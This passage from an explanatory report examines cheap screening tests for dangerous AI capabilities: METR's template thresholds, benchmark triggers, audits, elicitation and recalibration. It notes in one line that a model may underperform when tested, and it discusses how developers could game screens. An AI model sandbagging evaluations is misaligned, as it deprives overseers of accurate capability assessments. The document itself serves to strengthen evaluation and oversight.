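METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It comes closer to ordinary two-stage screening than the EU's rule does. A developer uses only low-cost tests as long as its models score below a general capability threshold, score below "pre-hazard" thresholds in dangerous fields, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer moves to full evaluation.

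METR suggests tests and gives earlier results for comparison, but leaves each developer to fill in the thresholds. These are some of its examples:

| Purpose | Test | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7% |
| General capability | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| General capability | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | GPT-4o 57.4%, human expert 79% |
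| Biological and chemical weapons | BioLP-Bench | GPT-4o 20%, average expert 38.4% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

A model needs full evaluation if it reaches the threshold on any one test. Meta's results for four open-weight models show why this rule helps. With a hypothetical BioLP-Bench threshold of 15%, three of the four would need full evaluation. One of the three is Code World Model, which would have been the lowest priority for further tests if an evaluator had used only multiple-choice biology questions.

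The general threshold backs up the specific ones, because a model that has become much more capable overall may be dangerous in ways that the short biology and cyber tests don't cover. The pre-hazard tests, in turn, catch a model that is unusually strong in a dangerous field but ordinary overall.

Under the rule on biological and chemical data, a model trained on the sequences of many viruses would go to full evaluation even if it did badly on every benchmark. METR notes that specialised biological design tools may need further measures. The template has no similar rule for training on hacking exercises, so a developer would have to rely on the cyber tests to detect its effects.

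The template's full evaluation is much more demanding than the screen. The developer looks for tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do, then tries to show that its model can't do them even with serious help, such as fine-tuning, the best available tools, and several copies of the model working together. If the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it has to add the required safeguards or stop development and deployment until it can.

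The developer repeats the process at least every six months and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. METR warns that these later measures may be inadequate for companies developing the most advanced models.

The template also asks developers to predict how much more compute a model would need to reach each threshold, and to share the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. This gives a small company time to find specialists before it needs them. But an estimate based on compute won't predict a jump caused by better training data or tools, so developers still have to run the tests.

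The general threshold is meant to sit conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more small developers will exceed the threshold, and the screen will save less work. A developer can reasonably raise it only if full evaluations have shown that models at the higher level are safe, not just because many models now exceed it.

### Triggers based on a single test

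METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, from Anthropic and OpenAI to smaller developers such as Magic. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of capability, which the developers compare with evaluation results. A policy also has to specify when the developer will run those evaluations, and a single benchmark would be the simplest trigger.

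Suppose a company that makes programming models starts testing a model for dangerous capabilities once it scores 50% on LiveCodeBench. The score is easy to check, and outsiders can rerun the benchmark. This rule could work well if the company's models become good at programming before they develop dangerous capabilities in other areas.

Different training could break that pattern. For example, the model that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate mathematics solutions would have moved further from the programming trigger while getting better at science questions. A programming trigger is therefore most useful for detecting cyberattack and AI research capabilities, and a company should have a separate trigger for biology.

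### When cheap screens are worth using

A short set of automated tests makes it possible to check many more models. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can't run a long laboratory or hacking study on every new model and modified version, but it could run the short tests on many of them and give its specialists the most worrying ones.

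Cheap screening also helps small developers. A company whose models are years behind the leading ones may not be able to afford a human trial in biology, and the trial would probably reveal little. If its only options were a full evaluation or no test, it might not test at all. A cheap screen at least gives it a reason to look for danger and a clear point at which to get help.

The case for screening is much weaker for leading models. Only a few appear each year, so evaluating them all fully costs little compared with the harm that one dangerous model could cause. Proxies are also least accurate for leading models, because these models are close in ability and because relationships fitted to weaker models can fail for stronger ones. A cheap test can still show that a leading model needs extra evaluation, but a low score shouldn't exempt it from full evaluation.

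A low score can also mislead customers or regulators, who may treat "below the threshold" as "safe". Without the screen, they would know that nobody had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Even an inaccurate screen reduces risk if the model would otherwise go untested, but the same screen can increase risk if it replaces a full evaluation.

A developer that wants to avoid a full evaluation may choose easy benchmarks, weak prompts or a high threshold, so someone else should set the threshold or at least approve it. An evaluator can also send some models to full evaluation regardless of their scores, such as those that will help run hospitals or power grids.

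### Making a screen more reliable

Using several proxies helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three tests each correlate with dangerous capability at 0.7, and their errors are independent. Their average correlates at 0.86, so the screen in the worked example would have to flag 28% of models instead of 51%. But if training in a dangerous field changes none of the three scores, the combined screen still misses about half of the specially trained models at the line. A short test from the dangerous field would help more than another general one.

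An evaluator could instead flag any model that does well on at least one test, as METR's template does. This catches models with unusual strengths but causes more false alarms. If five independent tests each flagged 10% of safe models, together they would flag 41%. Real tests are correlated, so they would flag fewer.

Private questions make it harder for developers to train on the answers, and replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak. Neither measure prevents practice on the same kind of question, which raised scores on unseen puzzles by over 20 points in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator should give both versions to the same models and adjust the threshold. Otherwise, the test may flag more or fewer models even when their capabilities haven't changed.

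Keeping the test secret doesn't help if a developer lowers its model's score by removing a whole subject from the training data. The evaluator would also need to test related practical skills and check whether the model quickly regains the missing knowledge when given search tools or further training.

Stronger elicitation also reduces misses. If poor prompts or a lack of tools lowered every new model's proxy score by half a standard deviation, a screen with a correlation of 0.9 and the old threshold would miss 31% of models at the danger line instead of 5%. A model may also underperform when it is being tested. The Code's full standard requires developers to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve and the tools that the model will have in normal use.

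Companies have met this standard in different ways. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported methods with the Code's requirements. These methods include flexible limits on output in cyber tests and several attempts per question in tests about weapons. An evaluator can't do all of this for every screening test, but can try stronger elicitation on a few models, measure how much their scores rise, and lower the threshold by at least that amount.

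Wide margins protect against many kinds of error, including ones that nobody has thought of, but they require more full evaluations, as the worked example showed. A margin also has to be wide enough for the particular error. One that allows only for random variation in the score won't cover a shift of a full standard deviation caused by special training.

Evaluators could fully evaluate a random sample of the models below the threshold to find dangerous ones that the screen missed. The yearly audit in METR's template instead checks whether the developer followed its policy. A developer could follow the policy and still miss a dangerous model because the proxy was poor.

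Audits can detect a widespread failure quickly. If special training had made a tenth of the models below the threshold dangerous, 30 random audits would have a 96% chance of including at least one dangerous model. Showing that misses are rare takes many more audits. If 60 audits found no dangerous models, up to about 5% of the models below the threshold could still be dangerous, the same share as among all models in the worked example. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 audits that found none.

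There are too few leading models for audits on that scale, which is another reason to evaluate all of them fully. There are many more weaker models, and an evaluator could audit more of those just below the threshold than of those far below it. The evaluator should still audit some low scorers, because a specially trained model could be among them.

Audits also provide the data for recalibration, which means refitting the relationship between proxy and target as new models appear. Without audits, the evaluator has full results only for the models it flagged. In the worked example, range restriction would lower the correlation from 0.90 among all models to about 0.70 among flagged models, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the proxy had become worse. The evaluator would also miss any new kind of dangerous model that scored below the threshold.

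The Code requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Yearly reviews may be too infrequent for screening tests. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about eight months, partly because of a change in software, so a threshold on a test like that could become useless between scheduled reviews.
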